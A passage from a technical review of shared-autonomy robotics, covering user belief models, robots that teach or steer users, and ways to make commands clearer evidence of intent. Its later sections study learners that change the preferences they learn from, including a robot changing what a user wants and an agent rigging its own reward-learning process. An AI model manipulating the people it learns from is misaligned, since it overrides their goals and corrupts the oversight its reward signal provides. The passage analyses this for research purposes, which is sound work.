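Getting the beliefs right may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, without restrictions on the rewards, two reward functions can explain the same behaviour under one set of dynamics but lead to different behaviour under another, however similar the two sets are. A robot faces this problem when it infers rewards using a person's mistaken beliefs about its dynamics and then acts under the real ones. Limiting the possible goals to a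 short list, such as three cups on a table, removes much of the ambiguity. Internal-to-real transfer avoids it altogether because it never infers a reward.

Reddy and colleagues vary the known goal to learn what dynamics a person believes in, whereas *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the dynamics to learn the reward. Its learner chooses the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates the task, and as few as two settings can be enough to learn the reward if they differ sufficiently. A robot could do something similar by changing how fast its arm responds, but this would help only if the person understood each new setting. Otherwise the robot would also have to learn what the person believes about each one.

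### What the robot's help does to the beliefs

The method also makes a stationarity assumption. Reddy and colleagues fit users' beliefs to unassisted play, then assume those beliefs stay the same with assistance. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the robot unintuitive. But assistance changes how the robot responds to commands, so the user is now learning different dynamics.

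If the transfer is perfect, it keeps the assumption true, because every command has the effect the person expects and they have no reason to revise their beliefs. Those beliefs, though wrong about the arm alone, are correct about the arm with assistance. A user model based on T_φ then also predicts their commands correctly, because their forecast of the next state already includes the robot's help.

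The same can happen when the robot misjudges what the person believes. Suppose a push moves the unassisted hand 2 centimetres. The person expects 1 centimetre, but the robot estimates that they expect 1.2, so it scales the movement to 1.2 centimetres. At first the hand moves slightly farther than the person expects, but with practice they come to expect 1.2. The robot's estimate has become true because the robot acted on it, as can happen in the refitting loops that Perdomo and colleagues study.

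Imperfect transfer gives people a reason to learn. On the rail, the assisted hand stops 1.25 centimetres after the person lets go, so a practised user will let go 1.25 centimetres early to make it stop at the cup. But a robot that also uses the user's old beliefs to infer goals will conclude that they were aiming short of the cup. If the person had expected a speed of 10 centimetres per second, the gap would be 5 centimetres, enough for the robot to mistake one cup for its neighbour.

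The lander study provides some evidence that beliefs stayed constant. After each person had finished, Reddy and colleagues fitted a model to that person's unassisted games alone and got the same model they had used to assist the person. Some participants had already played 45 games with assistance. But the model could only be selected from a limited set of game settings, so the method could have missed a small change. And if the assisted game behaved roughly as people expected, they had little reason to change their beliefs.

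People revise their beliefs about a device when it behaves differently from what they expect. *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects* describes earlier experiments in which an outside force pushed people's hands off course as they reached for a target. The participants learned to cancel the force within a single experiment. Golub and colleagues saw similar learning in one of their monkeys when they changed how some of its brain cells moved the cursor. Over the session, the monkey's internal model shifted toward the new mapping, then back when they restored the old one. Some mismatch remained each time, so practice improves beliefs but doesn't make them fully accurate.

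Perfect transfer also keeps the user from learning how the arm really moves, because the robot always does what they expect. They will brake too late again if the assistance fails or they have to use another arm.

Other kinds of assistance are harder to model this way. With hindsight optimization, the effect of a push depends on the robot's current belief about the user's goal, so the same push in the same place can move the hand differently a second later. T_φ(x′|x,u) has no term for that belief, so if it were fitted to assisted recordings, it would describe a person who expects the robot's average behaviour, even if the user has learned to predict when the robot will take over.

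## User beliefs that change while the robot helps

Reddy and colleagues fit a user's internal dynamics model once and hold it constant while the robot assists. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) lets the model change with every movement the person sees. The robot partly causes those movements, so its help affects what the person believes about the arm, and those beliefs affect the next command. A robot that can predict how these beliefs change can also choose its help to influence them.

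### A rule for how beliefs change

Let θ_t be the person's belief at step t about something they are still learning. It may be how the arm responds to commands, which goal they want, or how they prefer to reach it. The learning rule is

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_0, x_0, …, x_{t+1}, u_0, …, u_t).

The person's next belief depends on their initial belief, their commands so far, and every state so far, including the one that followed the latest command. The robot's actions are not an input to this rule, but they influence the belief by changing the states. If the robot drags the hand to the left, the person learns from seeing it move left.

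The person chooses commands according to the Boltzmann model, planning as if θ_t were correct. This leaves out people who give a command just to see what the arm will do, as some participants in the cup study did.

Nobody can record θ_t directly, so Tian and colleagues infer it from the commands of people who are still learning to steer. They search for the initial belief and the parameters of f that maximize

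Σ log p(u_t|x_t; θ_t),

where the sum covers every step of every recording and the rule supplies each θ_t. If someone pushes too gently at first and harder after seeing the arm lag, the rule has to produce a sequence of beliefs that explains both.

In general this fit is too slow to compute. Someone with new beliefs has a new policy, so the computer would have to solve a new planning problem at every step. The researchers therefore use a linear-quadratic approximation. The person expects the next state to be Ax + Bu and minimizes the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The best command is then

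u\* = −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

where P solves the Riccati equation

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q.

The probability of each command follows a bell curve centred on u\*. A and B represent the user's beliefs about the arm, and Q and R represent the user's preferences. When the user has a goal, x is the distance from it. The solution of the Riccati equation has known derivatives, so the computer can improve the rule by gradient descent.

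The rule f is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. At each step it takes the state, the command and the next state, and outputs the next belief. This avoids deciding in advance whether people learn by Bayes' rule, by small corrections or in some other way. But the transformer needs a lot of data and may fail for people who learn differently from those in the recordings.

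### Choosing help for its effect on beliefs

Once the robot has the rule for how a person's belief changes, it can plan over pairs of state and belief (x, θ) instead of states alone. A push from the robot changes the next state, which changes the person's next belief and so their later commands. Tian and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes the total reward, and the arm executes an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's.

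To make the robot a teacher, they give it this reward at each step:

−‖θ_t − θ\*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖².

Here θ\* is the truth about the arm, u is the executed command and u_H is the person's command. The robot loses reward when the person's beliefs are wrong and when u differs from u_H.

The best way for a robot to correct a user's belief may be to exaggerate the error in it. Suppose the arm moves 0.5 centimetres per unit of push, but the person thinks it moves 1. After each push, they shift their estimate a fifth of the way toward what they saw. Without help, the estimate is 0.70 after four pushes. If the robot holds the arm back so that it moves only 0.2 centimetres per unit, the estimate is 0.53 after four pushes, which is almost right. But the robot has to stop in time, because after ten such pushes the estimate would be 0.29, much further from the true value than the 0.55 an unaided person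 would have reached.

Earlier work on rehabilitation used a simpler learning rule. In *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007), ten healthy people walked on a treadmill while a robot pushed one leg upward to imitate an impairment. In the paper's model, the walker's muscle force on each step is f_H times the previous force, minus a correction proportional to the last error. Emken and colleagues derived the assistance that best balances the walker's error against the robot's force. The robot carries over a fraction f_H/(1 + λs²) of its force to the next step, where λ is the weight on its force and s is the stiffness of the leg. This fraction is always smaller than f_H, so the help fades faster than the walker's own adaptation and the walker cannot come to depend on it.

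Tian and colleagues first tested their method on simulated human learners, whose true beliefs they knew. The learners had to keep a lunar lander upright without knowing exactly how strongly its engine would tilt it, or steer a robot arm through a series of goals with a faulty motor that made it lag in one direction. Some learners adjusted their beliefs after every observation, while others ignored small discrepancies. As the fitted rule got better at explaining commands, it also got better at predicting beliefs. The teaching robot corrected beliefs about as quickly as a robot that had been given the true rule, and faster than random pushes or no help. It stopped intervening once the beliefs were accurate, except on the arm task with the learner who ignored small discrepancies, where it had to keep intervening.

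These simulated people learn in an unusual way, by shifting their beliefs to make the executed command, including the robot's share, a more probable choice. In effect, they treat the robot as an expert demonstrator rather than comparing the arm's movement with what they expected. The simulations therefore show that the method can recover this kind of learning, but not that people learn this way.

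### Teaching ten people to steer a biased arm

In the user study, people pointed with a finger at a webcam to move a real seven-joint arm around four goals arranged in a diamond. Software made the arm drift along one of two axes. Twelve people first learned to steer it without help, and Tian and colleagues fitted the learning rule to the recordings. Ten others then steered it with and without active teaching, with a different direction of drift in each condition. They made three attempts of about a minute per condition.

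Since beliefs cannot be observed, Tian and colleagues measured how far each command was from the best one for the arm's true dynamics. Commands were closer to the best ones with teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot exaggerated the drift at first, and people then followed the diamond more closely than they did without teaching. But they did not report controlling the arm better (p = 0.689) or understanding it better (p = 0.299). The researchers suggest that the attempts were too short for people to notice a difference.

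The commands are stronger evidence that people steered better than that their beliefs changed. If people learned faster with teaching, the gap between the conditions should have grown from the first half of the interaction to the second, but the change was not significant (p = 0.098). The robot was also still modifying the motion during the measurements. If it exaggerates a drift to the left, a person who only corrects what they see will push further right, which also compensates for the arm's real drift. Their commands can therefore improve while their beliefs stay the same. A final attempt with the same drift and no help would have distinguished changed beliefs from reactions to the modified motion.

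The study also reintroduces the stationarity assumption in another form. The twelve people in the training group learned without help, so the robot had to assume that people learn by the same rule when it deliberately distorts what they see. In the simulations, the training data had included random robot actions to cover such cases.

### Changing what the person wants

In two more simulations, the people understood the arm but could change their minds about the task. In one, they wanted to put an object in one of three trays and had not noticed that only one had enough room. In the other, they moved the hand straight toward a cup, although a grasp was more likely to succeed if the hand moved above the cup first and then straight down.

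The robot learned to change what the person wanted, although its reward covered only success at the task, effort and respect for the person's commands. To see why, suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step toward a full tray, or 1.5 points for each step on which it overrides the person instead. If the person will never change their mind, overriding always loses more points, so the robot lets them continue. If three steps of overriding would change their mind, the robot loses 4.5 points in total by overriding, compared with 20 points by letting them continue for twenty steps.

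The simulated robot followed this pattern, intervening more at the beginning and helping less later. It ended with a lower task cost than a robot that assumed a static user. The second robot worked against the person for a while, but not hard enough to change their mind, and eventually carried out their commands.

The influence depends partly on how Tian and colleagues built the simulated people. One type updates its belief about which tray it wants by Bayes' rule, using the executed command as evidence. Half of that command comes from the robot, so these people treat the robot's push as a sign of their own preference. A robot makes the same mistake when it counts its own motion as evidence of the person's goal. Real people sometimes adopt a robot's goal, as in the bottle study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, but they may not do so by this rule.

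The simulations also assume that the robot already knows the right tray or the right way to approach the cup. A robot that has to infer the goal might be only 60 per cent sure of B. If it then acted as though B were certain, and could change anyone's mind, everyone would eventually steer toward B. The robot's confidence would rise to nearly 100 per cent, although 40 per cent of its users had originally wanted something else. Their later commands would not reveal the mistake. Whether such influence is acceptable even when the robot is right is a separate question.

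### Whether the person blames the arm or the robot

In the fitted model, people plan as if the robot exerted no force. Tian and colleagues intend this assumption for people who are working alone or do not realize how the robot is guiding them. Someone who knows that the robot is holding the arm back may attribute the resistance to the robot and learn nothing about the arm.

Experiments on reaching show that such attributions matter. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, had people steer a cursor with a hand they could not see. The researchers gradually rotated the cursor's direction by up to 70 degrees, and people adjusted their reaches to compensate. In some trials the researchers removed the cursor and asked people to move straight to the target, but their reaches were still off by 10 to 14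 degrees. This after-effect was 6.4 degrees smaller in a group told about the rotation in advance, and 9.2 degrees larger in a group told only that repeated movements can bias the hand. Telling users that the robot will exaggerate the arm's faults might therefore make the lesson less effective.

People can also learn how a partner behaves. In *Learning to shape virtual patient locomotor patterns*, participants used a handle to correct the gait of a simulated patient. Their after-effects, and how their skill carried over to new conditions, suggest they had formed an internal model of the patient's leg. A practised robot user may likewise have one set of beliefs about the robot arm and another about the assistance.

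Another risk comes from assuming that people choose nearly the best command for their beliefs. Tian and colleagues warn that if people plan short-sightedly, for example, the transformer will attribute their commands to false beliefs. Slow reactions could also cause errors, as they could in the lander study. The robot might then exaggerate the arm's inertia to teach someone who already understands it, leaving them with a false belief.

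### Three explanations for a changed command

These possibilities make a changed command ambiguous. Suppose a person tries to reach a goal in a single push and chooses

u = (1 − l)(g − x)/b,

where g is the position of the goal, b is how far they think the arm moves per unit of push, and l is the share of the distance they leave to the robot. At first g is 20 centimetres, b is 1 and l is 0, so from x = 0 they push with 20 units. Later they push with only 10 from the same place. They may have a new goal, they may have changed their belief about the arm, or they may be relying on the robot:

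| Reason for the weaker push | Push from 0 cm | Push from 10 cm | First push from 0 cm after being told the help is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is now at 10 cm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| They think the arm moves 2 cm per unit | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| They leave half the distance to the robot | 10 | 5 | 20 |

A robot that considers only the first explanation would stop halfway to the cup. Pushes from a second position would show whether the goal had moved, and switching off the help would show whether the person had been relying on it. If the help had instead made the arm seem more responsive than it is, the person would also return to 20 units, but only after seeing the unassisted arm fall short.

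Researchers can rule out a change of goal by assigning the goal, provided that people accept it. They can also withdraw the help without warning, which movement scientists call a catch trial. *Learning to push and learning to move* used catch trials with people who had practised pressing on a soft surface. When the surface unexpectedly became rigid again, they overshot, which showed that they had changed their planned command and were not just correcting errors as they arose. A planned command can allow for either the arm or the robot, so researchers need to announce the withdrawal to find out which one it allows for.

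Researchers can also ask people where they are aiming. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (Wilterson and Taylor, 2021), 12 people tapped their intended direction before each reach, while the cursor moved at 45 degrees to the hand. On the first day, deliberate re-aiming accounted for 28.1 degrees of the correction and unconscious adaptation for 16.7. By the fifth day, some people relied entirely on re-aiming and others entirely on adaptation. A learning rule fitted to the average person, like the one in the robot study, would misdescribe both groups. Self-reports also have limits, because Wang and colleagues found that part of aiming is unconscious.

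Comparing how the same person performs with and without help can also show what they are ready to learn. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) scored each driving skill by how much better a student performed with assistance, then coached the skills with the largest gains. In a study with 50 people, this coaching improved driving more than practising alone did. But the assisted score includes the robot's own driving, so the gain does not measure how the student's commands changed.

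A change in a repeatedly refitted user model does not by itself show that the user has changed. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, makes this point about a study in which people moved a cursor with muscle signals while the decoder adapted to them. The researchers estimated each person's response by linear regression over successive stretches of data. Suppose someone's push always equals the error, up to a limit of 1. If the errors are all 2 units, the regression gives a response of 0.5 per unit. If better help reduces the errors to 1 unit, the regression gives 1 per unit, although the person is following the same rule.

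Waggoner's proof covers the opposite case, in which a person's response varies within each stretch but the regression gives the same result as it would for someone whose response never changes. The proposed remedies are to vary the decoder at random, to model the user's hidden state under explicit restrictions, and to run longer experiments with fewer decoder resets.

### Tracking beliefs over many encounters

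The way users learn about the robot may also change. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that influenced people in the first few encounters but lost that influence as people learned to avoid or ignore them. The proposed robot keeps a probability distribution over how a person's strategy changes in response to its actions, and updates that distribution as they interact. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in a driving simulator, it maintained its influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 encounters.

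In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) estimate both how strongly a driver believes that a robot car will yield and the driver's current strategy, meaning how they weigh progress against safety. The belief changes more slowly than the strategy. A particle filter keeps 20 guesses about the belief, each with 50 guesses about the strategy. The belief affects the driving only through the strategy, so the driver's actions alone are not enough to determine both. The filter therefore also uses the gap between the cars and how quickly it is closing.

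Thirty people drove through 20 merges with each of three versions of the robot. The filter's estimates agreed closely with beliefs that Mun and colleagues calculated afterwards from the full recordings. But both methods assumed that belief follows the gap between the cars, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either was right. Asking drivers before each merge whether they expected the robot to yield would have been a more independent check.

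The study also measured how influence affects trust. Drivers took advantage of the version that behaved predictably, but their median trust in it was 5 out of 7. A version that kept them uncertain made them yield more often, but its trust score was only 2. The third version switched between the two approaches and scored 3. A robot arm and its user rarely compete as two drivers do, so an assistive robot has less reason to be unpredictable.

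*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* is closer to assistive control and also updates its estimate of the user during the task, but it assumes the goal is known and fixed. If the person changed their goal, the system would have to attribute the new motion to a change in how they reason about the robot.

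## Getting evidence that the robot's help distorts less

A designer can use a better user model to reinterpret commands that the robot's help has already changed. The designer can also change the interaction so that the commands are clearer evidence of intent. Researchers have tried showing people which goal the robot believes they have, moving the robot to places where different goals call for different commands, tracking people's gaze as well as their joystick input, and training assistance that never estimates a goal. People still react to the robot in all four cases, but some of their reactions become easier to interpret.

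### Displaying the goal belief

A person who can't see the robot's belief has to guess it from the arm's motion. If two objects lie in the same direction, the motion doesn't reveal which one the robot has chosen. The person may then keep steering unnecessarily, or stop when the robot needs correcting.

In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) gave people an augmented-reality headset and a wristband. The headset drew a path from the robot's hand to each possible goal. Paths to improbable goals were transparent, and the others turned from grey to orange as their goals became more probable. The wristband squeezed the wearer's wrist and vibrated when the robot needed a command.

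To decide when to use the wristband, the robot calculates how much its uncertainty could cost:

C(x) = Σ_g b(g) [Q_g(x,a_g) − Q_g(x,a)],

where a_g is the best action for goal g and a is the assistance the robot is about to give. While the hand is far from two shelves, C is small because nearly the same movement suits both. Once the paths to the shelves diverge, C passes a threshold and the wristband vibrates at the top and bottom, which prompts the person to push up or down. The robot chooses the pair of directions that should reveal most about the goal, assuming that the person follows the prompt.

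Ten people steered a robot arm through four tasks while playing a game on a screen they couldn't watch at the same time as the robot. They used the headset, the wristband, both together, or a game screen that also displayed the belief and alerts. They spent less time on the joystick with both devices together than in any other condition (p < 0.01). The headset alone did not significantly reduce joystick time compared with the screen (p = 0.55), perhaps because people can't use a display while looking elsewhere.

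Mullen and colleagues also report that the combination made teaching more efficient. They measured efficiency as the final probability the robot gave the right goal, divided by joystick time. This ratio rises when people steer for less time, even if the robot's estimate is no better, so it doesn't show that each command became clearer evidence.

A display can also change what a command means. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, showed people the robot's belief as percentages. In an online study, 25 people watched an arm start moving toward one of three objects, then chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Ten others steered a real arm. Both groups gave less input with the display (p < 0.005). This supports the idea that people let the robot continue when they see that it is right. The researchers also conclude that people intervene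 more when it is wrong, but the totals they report don't separate the two cases.

They then included the display in the user model. Without it, the cost of a command u for goal g is the change in distance to g plus the effort |u|. With it, the cost is

(change in distance to g) + b(g)|u|.

Effort counts in full when the display shows that the robot is sure of the person's goal, because the person doesn't need to push. It hardly counts when the robot gives that goal a low probability, since the person then has a reason to push.

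Suppose the display shows 90 per cent for A on the left and 10 per cent for B on the right, with β = 1. A push to the right that moves the hand by one unit favours B by 16 to 1, while an equal push to the left favours A by only 3.3 to 1. Without the display term, either push would favour its target by 7.4 to 1. The robot therefore gives more weight to a push that corrects the display than to one that agrees with it.

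Doing nothing should count as evidence too. If the person can push left, push right or do nothing, this cost function makes doing nothing 1.7 times as probable for someone who wants A as for someone who wants B. But Hoegerman and colleagues leave the normalising sum over commands out of their update, so doing nothing scores zero for every goal. In their system, letting go gives the robot a growing share of control without making it more confident.

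Twelve people compared this system with hindsight optimization, which they used both with and without the display. They gave significantly less input with the new system in each of three kitchen tasks. The rule that hands over control could explain this result by itself, and the study doesn't report how often the robot's belief was right.

### Moving so that the user can see the belief

A display needs extra hardware and takes attention away from the task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, instead had the robot reveal its leading goal g\* by how it moved. They score each action a by

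L(a) = log p(a|x,g\*) − max_{g≠g\*} log p(a|x,g).

Here p is the ordinary user model, applied to the robot's action as if a person had chosen it. L is large when the movement would make sense for g\* and for no other goal. The robot maximizes λL plus a term for getting close to g\*. At λ = 0 it takes the efficient path, and with a larger λ its path curves away from the other objects.

Twenty people tried this on a screen with two objects only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Halfway through each trial, the program paused so they could report whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred.

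| Weight on legibility (λ) | Said the robot understood them | Named the inferred goal correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% |
| 5 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% |

Without legible motion, people were almost guessing. At λ = 10, some found the robot too assertive and preferred λ = 5. Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their input by 27 per cent, but trials took 12 per cent longer because the path was less direct.

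Liu and colleagues did not directly test a robot that was confident in the wrong goal, but they warn that legible motion could make such a mistake harder for the user to ignore. The direction of movement also doesn't show how sure the robot is, because the robot signals its leading goal as clearly at 51 per cent confidence as at 99. Its confidence affects only how much control it takes. As confidence rises, the user's share falls from 0.6 to as little as 0.2.

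The robot still infers the goal with a fixed user model, and legible motion gives people something new to react to. If the robot swings left to show that it has chosen A, someone who wants A may push right to straighten the path, and the robot would count that push as evidence for B. This is the same error as misreading a braking command, but the robot's attempt to communicate causes it.

### Going where the goals call for different commands

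Hindsight optimization never acts to gather information. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, describes work with Brenna Argall on a robot that does so when it is unsure of the goal. It looks for states where the next command should reveal the most, measured by the mutual information between command and goal:

I(x) = Σ_g b(g) Σ_u p(u|x,g) log₂ [p(u|x,g) / p(u|x)],

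where p(u|x) is the probability of the command averaged over the goal belief. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle which of two equally probable goals is right.

Suppose A and B are equally probable, with A ahead on the left and B ahead on the right. From far away, people push forward to reach either one, so the command reveals nothing about their goal and I is zero. Suppose that between the objects, people push toward their goal 70 per cent of the time, do nothing 20 per cent and push away 10 per cent, as they did without help in the earlier four-command example. Each command is then worth 0.37 bits on average, so a robot that is unsure of the goal should move the hand between the objects. Gopinath subtracts a penalty for distance from the probable goals, so that the robot prefers informative places that also bring it closer to finishing.

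However, people also react to the robot's move to an informative place, because that move is itself assistance. If the hand is still moving fast toward B when the person responds, they may brake or rest. With the assisted probabilities from the same example, a command provides only 0.25 bits of information, even if the robot interprets it correctly. A robot with a fixed user model would still predict 0.37 bits and would then misinterpret the command. The robot therefore has to stop before the person responds or use a model of how people react to the move.

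Gopinath's system takes turns with the user. When the user's goal is uncertain, the robot uses its turn to move to the most informative place nearby, then hands over control. The user returns the turn by giving no input for about two seconds, so a pause has an agreed meaning. Nine people used a sip-and-puff interface to steer a simulated robot that could move in only one dimension at a time. In the comparison condition, the robot used its turn to move toward the most probable goal. With informative moves, people switched control modes less often, took fewer turns and finished sooner. They succeeded in 93 per cent of trials with informative moves and 90 per cent in the comparison condition.

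The person's commands are free of the robot's influence only briefly, because the robot also blends in assistance during the person's turn. With three possible goals, the robot's share of control reaches 0.8 once the most likely goal has a probability of 40 per cent. One informative command can therefore bring strong assistance before the person gives the next one.

An earlier version changed only which movements the interface controlled. Suppose two cups are at the same height, one on the left and one on the right. Pushing sideways shows which one the person wants and pushing up or down doesn't, so the robot switches the interface to sideways movement. The switch itself doesn't move the arm, so the person has no new motion to react to.

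When eight people could request such a switch by pressing a button, they needed fewer button presses than when they chose the mode themselves. But they were no faster, and they succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials, compared with 97.9 per cent. Some requested an informative mode and then left it without giving a command. Gopinath suggests that they may not have understood how their commands could help the robot.

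Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply a similar idea to longer tasks. They look for "critical decision points", where different goals call for different next actions. They score a state by adding up how much the predicted actions differ for every pair of goals. In one example, a person is making either a salad or a stew. The robot makes progress on the task by fetching ingredients that both dishes need, and leaves the person to reveal the goal by putting the kale in the bowl or the pan.

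In a simulation with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this method added 0.70 unnecessary steps. A comparison method that emphasized information gain more added 7.02, because the robot often committed to ingredients that the recipe didn't need. When Ghose and colleagues tried two recipes with a real robot, their method needed one and three extra steps, while the other methods needed between seven and ten.

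One of the researchers played the cook in the real-robot trials, and the simulated cooks always followed a recipe for a fixed goal. Neither test shows how ordinary users would react to a robot that keeps leaving the decisive step to them. Users might learn to take that step sooner, which would help the robot, or they might wait for the robot to take it.

### Adding gaze to the joystick

Aronson and Admoni show that a person's joystick commands tend to give evidence of their goal when the robot needs it. If two possible goals both call for moving forward, the person's command doesn't distinguish them, but the robot doesn't yet need to know which is right. If the goals call for different movements, someone who follows the Boltzmann model will probably give different commands. Aronson and Admoni prove that the robot's expected loss falls to zero as the loss from choosing the wrong movement grows,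 provided that the worst possible loss doesn't grow too fast. For example, with three possible commands, β = 1 and a loss of 5 for either wrong movement, the expected loss is below 0.07.

This argument fails when the joystick controls only some of the arm's movements at a time. A person may start by moving the robot's hand forward no matter which cup they want, while a robot that knew the goal could already be moving the hand sideways. People often look at an object before reaching for it, so gaze might reveal the goal sooner.

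Twelve people tested this from home, using a joystick to steer a robot arm in the laboratory toward one of two cups while a sensor tracked their eyes. The robot inferred the goal from the joystick, from gaze, or from both by multiplying the probabilities from each. Trials took longer with gaze alone than with either of the other methods (p < 0.002). The combination was no better overall than the joystick alone.

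Gaze seemed to help when it gave an early estimate. In 21 of the 47 combined trials, the estimate came within the first 20 seconds, and those trials were shorter and needed less joystick input than trials without gaze. But people weren't assigned at random to look early. Someone who looks straight at the right cup may also have a clearer plan for reaching it, which would shorten the trial even if the robot ignored gaze.

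Assistance can change where people look. When the robot inferred the goal only from gaze, a stray glance at the wrong cup could send the arm toward it. The person then watched the hand and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, and the robot treated these looks as more evidence for that cup. Even pushing the joystick as far as possible toward the other cup could not correct the estimate. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave in and changed their goal. Eight of the twelve participants never noticed that the robot was responding to their gaze, so this feedback loop doesn't require a deliberate reaction.

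The gaze model is wrong in the same way as a fixed user model. Suppose that while the arm is far away, people look at the cup they want six times as often as at the other. Once the robot's hand is beside cup A, they may look at A equally often whether they want to grasp it or avoid it. A look at A is then no evidence for either goal, but a robot that still counts each look as 6 to 1 evidence for A reaches odds of 216 to 1 after three looks.

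Joystick commands can provide evidence against the gaze estimate, but multiplying the two probabilities assumes that gaze and commands are independent given the goal. That is doubtful because both respond to the arm's movement. For example, a robot that rushes toward the right cup might make the person brake and look at the hand. The likelihood of each reaction would then have to account for what the robot was doing.

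In 33 of 95 trials in the study, people never looked at a cup in a way that revealed their goal, perhaps because they already knew where the cups were or could see them from the corner of their eye. The study reports no comparison of gaze with and without assistance, so it doesn't show how much gaze changes when the robot is right. The HARMONIC recordings, which Aronson and Admoni used to train their gaze model, would allow that comparison.

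### Helping without estimating a goal

Before estimating lunar lander players' beliefs, Reddy, Dragan and Levine developed a method that needs no list of goals and no user model. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they train a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action from the robot's state and the person's current command. The network learns from a reward that combines a part known in advance, such as a penalty for flying too fast, with a part that depends on whether the person's task succeeded.

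The robot discards the poor actions and executes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command, even if another has a higher value. Let the worst action have value 0 and the best have value V. The robot keeps every action worth at least (1 − τ)V, where τ sets its tolerance. If left is worth 10, doing nothing 7 and right 0, then at τ = 0.6 the cutoff is 4. If the person chooses to do nothing, the robot does nothing, although left would be slightly better. The researchers chose this rule because people steer by watching the effects of their commands, which is difficult when the robot keeps ignoring those commands.

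Twelve people played Lunar Lander with and without this assistance, and all of them landed more often and crashed less often with it. Four people who flew a real quadrotor also did better as a group with the assistance.

Like internal-to-real transfer, this method has no goal belief to distort. But people still react to what the robot does, and the network must interpret their commands using what it learned in training. The quadrotor pilots gave input at a steady rate when they flew alone. With assistance, they first turned the drone so that its camera faced the assigned object, then let the robot fly to the landing pad. Reddy and colleagues expect users to adapt to the interface, and suggest that modelling this adaptation might improve training and help establish whether it converges.

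Their simulations show how assistance could fail when a user's style changes. One simulated pilot flew almost perfectly but was slow to change commands. Another only fired the side thruster toward the landing site and left everything else to the robot. Assistance trained with the second pilot succeeded in 46 of that pilot's 100 games, but assistance trained with the slow pilot never succeeded when the second pilot used it. People make a similar change when they learn to point coarsely and leave the details to the robot, as some players did in the bubble-popping game. Retraining the network on their new commands would lead to the same cycle as refitting a user model.

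Avoiding goal inference also hurts performance when a good user model is available. With the slow pilot, inferring the landing site by Bayes' rule worked better than giving the network the raw commands, because the user model was approximately right.

The lander study also distinguished letting go from choosing to do nothing. When the player pressed no key, the robot took full control. A separate key meant "use no thrusters", and the robot treated that as a command like any other. A joystick system could offer a similar button, so the robot would not have to guess what every pause means.

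### Choosing between the four

| Change to the interaction | What the user has to do | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Show the belief by display or motion | Notice it, understand it and correct mistakes | Commands that respond to the display or motion, unless the user model includes them |
| Move to informative places | Accept detours or turns, and respond with a revealing command | Reactions to the move itself and to the help that follows |
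| Add gaze | Nothing deliberate, but the robot must be able to track their eyes | Looks that follow the arm instead of the goal |
| Estimate no goal | Help to train the system by using it and reporting success | Changes in how the person gives commands after training |

A display is a good choice for someone who can steer well but tires easily, because it shows them when they can stop. It is less useful to someone who has trouble making corrections, since seeing the robot's mistake doesn't make it easier to push the joystick. That person may benefit more from informative places, where a single command can make the goal clear, or from gaze, which takes no extra effort.

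Some of the methods would work well together. If the robot stopped at an informative place and displayed its belief there, the person could respond to the belief without also correcting a moving arm. The robot would still need a user model that included the display, but it would no longer have to work out whether a push was meant to slow the arm or change its goal.

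## Preference learners that influence the people they learn from

A video service bases its recommendations on what people have watched, and those recommendations affect what they want to watch next. Training a chatbot on users' ratings creates a similar loop, because the chatbot's answers can change the opinions and moods behind the ratings. As in shared autonomy, the learner's output changes the person whose behaviour it learns from next. These learners estimate a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, but what the person wants may change along with their behaviour.

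### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting to maximize it. In the main example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats that parent's answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so it scores 10 and medicine scores 1.

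Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximizes the final score asks the mother, and so chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. This remains true if asking the mother costs a point whatever the career:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score if banking is the right career | 9 | 10 |
| Score if medicine is the right career | 0 | 1 |
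| Career that the answer selects | Banking | Medicine |
| Score the child receives | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better for either career, but the child still asks the mother, because her answer selects the reward function that is easier to satisfy.

To define the problem, let h be the complete history of an interaction and P(R|h) the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after h. The average reward function after h is

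e(h) = Σ_R P(R|h) R.

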